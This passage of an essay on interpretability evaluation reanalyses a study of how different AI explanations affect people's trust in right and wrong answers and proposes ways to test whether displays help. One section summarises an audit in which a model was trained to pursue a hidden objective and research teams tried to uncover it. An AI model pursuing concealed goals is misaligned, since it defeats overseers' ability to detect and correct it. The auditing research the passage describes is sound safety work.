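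Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the full text the model produced while working on the problem, a summary of that text, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. The fourth column of the table shows false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

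| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | n/a |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |

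People most often found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterward. The group shown this argument also accepted more wrong answers than any other group. People found the full reasoning helpful least often, although it was the only text the model had produced on the way to its answer. But their judgments were correct 60.4 percent of the time with either the full reasoning or the two-sided arguments, compared with 58.3 percent with the one-sided argument and 53.8 percent with the answer alone.

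By a simple measure, every kind of explanation in the table helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure is the share of right answers people accepted minus the share of wrong answers they accepted. This gap was 6 points with the answer alone, 15 with the summary, 16 with the one-sided argument, and 21 with either the two-sided arguments or the full reasoning. These results don't support the abstract's claim that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade without informing, and that only two-sided arguments improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

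False trust is defined here as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so it can fall even when people accept more wrong answers. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who saw the one-sided argument would accept 74 right and 58 wrong, so 43.9 percent of the answers they accepted would be wrong. People who saw only the answer would accept about 60 right and 54 wrong, which gives 47.3 percent. If each wrong answer that someone accepts does serious harm, the share of wrong answers that people accept is the better measure, and two-sided arguments did best on it.

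These differences are also uncertain. Each group judged about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7 points. The groups shown one-sided and two-sided arguments differed by 11 points in how often they accepted wrong answers, which could be due to chance.

The results for helpfulness are the most relevant to interfaces, and high ratings were not a sign of good judgment. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and were right in 56 percent of their judgments. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 36 percent and were right in 67 percent. People rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so they may have called an explanation helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

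These findings all concern text, so they are only indirect evidence about pictures. But a dashboard that shows only top-activating examples resembles a one-sided argument, because every example supports the label. A two-sided version would add examples that count against the label. It is unclear whether this would make readers more discerning or only more hesitant.

### Do interpretability researchers do better?

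Most participants in these studies were members of the public or students. The main audience for dashboards and attribution graphs is other researchers, and few experiments have tested them. Expertise may not protect them much, since Kaur and colleagues studied working data scientists, and experts did no better than laypeople at predicting the responses of vision units from synthetic images.

A 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, is closer to the researchers' own work. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to identify it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, probing the model's behavior and searching its training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed.

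This tests judgment, because the organizers knew the right answer, but it doesn't show whether pictures helped. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data as well as interpretability tools, so their success could have come from any of these. To isolate a dashboard's effect, organizers would have to show dashboards to only some of the teams, otherwise give all the teams the same access, and repeat this with many teams and several models. Some of the models should have no hidden objective, to measure how often researchers report one anyway.

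### How to test whether a display helps

Barez and colleagues warn that current practice in interpretability rewards explanations that are persuasive over those that are faithful. They propose a measure that a merely persuasive display would fail:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people correctly predict 65 percent of a model's responses with a chart and 55 percent without it, the chart's utility is 10 percentage points. A similar measure, debugging utility, compares how often people fix a model's errors with and without the explanation. Barez and colleagues also recommend checking whether different people interpret an explanation the same way. This check is useful, but people could all agree on a mistaken interpretation.

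To test charts of chatbots' personalities, researchers could ask people to predict how each chatbot will reply to new questions, such as whether it will agree with a user who makes a false claim. They should score the predictions against the chatbot's actual replies, not the chart. About half of the chatbots should agree with the user and half should object. If 90 percent agreed, a person who always predicted agreement would be right 90 percent of the time without understanding the chatbots.

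The minimum comparison is a group that sees no explanation, but two other groups would be more informative. One could see a chart that belongs to a different chatbot. If their trust rises as much as it does with the right chart, their reassurance doesn't come from the chart's content, as with the empty reasons at the copying machine. Another group could see a chart in the same style that a language model made from the system prompt, without access to activations. If this chart improves predictions equally well, the display is useful but the model's internals add nothing to it. *Neural Transparency* especially needs this comparison, because its chart depends entirely on a prompt that the user has just written.

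Reliance needs a separate task. A common method is to have people give their own answer, show them the model's answer, and let them revise. The weight they give to the advice is

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (model's answer − first answer)

Someone who prices an apartment at $800,000, sees the model's price of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Moving halfway is sensible if the model is usually right, but harmful if the model has misjudged an apartment with three bathrooms. An average weight can't distinguish these cases, so researchers should report the weight separately for good and bad advice. Palod and colleagues attribute this point to earlier research.

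Such studies also have to be larger than most so far. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 55 to 60 percent, researchers need about 1,500 independent judgments in each group. With 200, as in the study of exam answers, they could reliably detect only an improvement of about 14 points. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that studies with people are expensive, and that an explanation may be clear to an interpretability researcher but not to a doctor, or the other way around. Researchers should therefore recruit the people who will use the display. They should also keep asking how helpful it was, because people won't use a display they dislike, but report that rating alongside the accuracy score.
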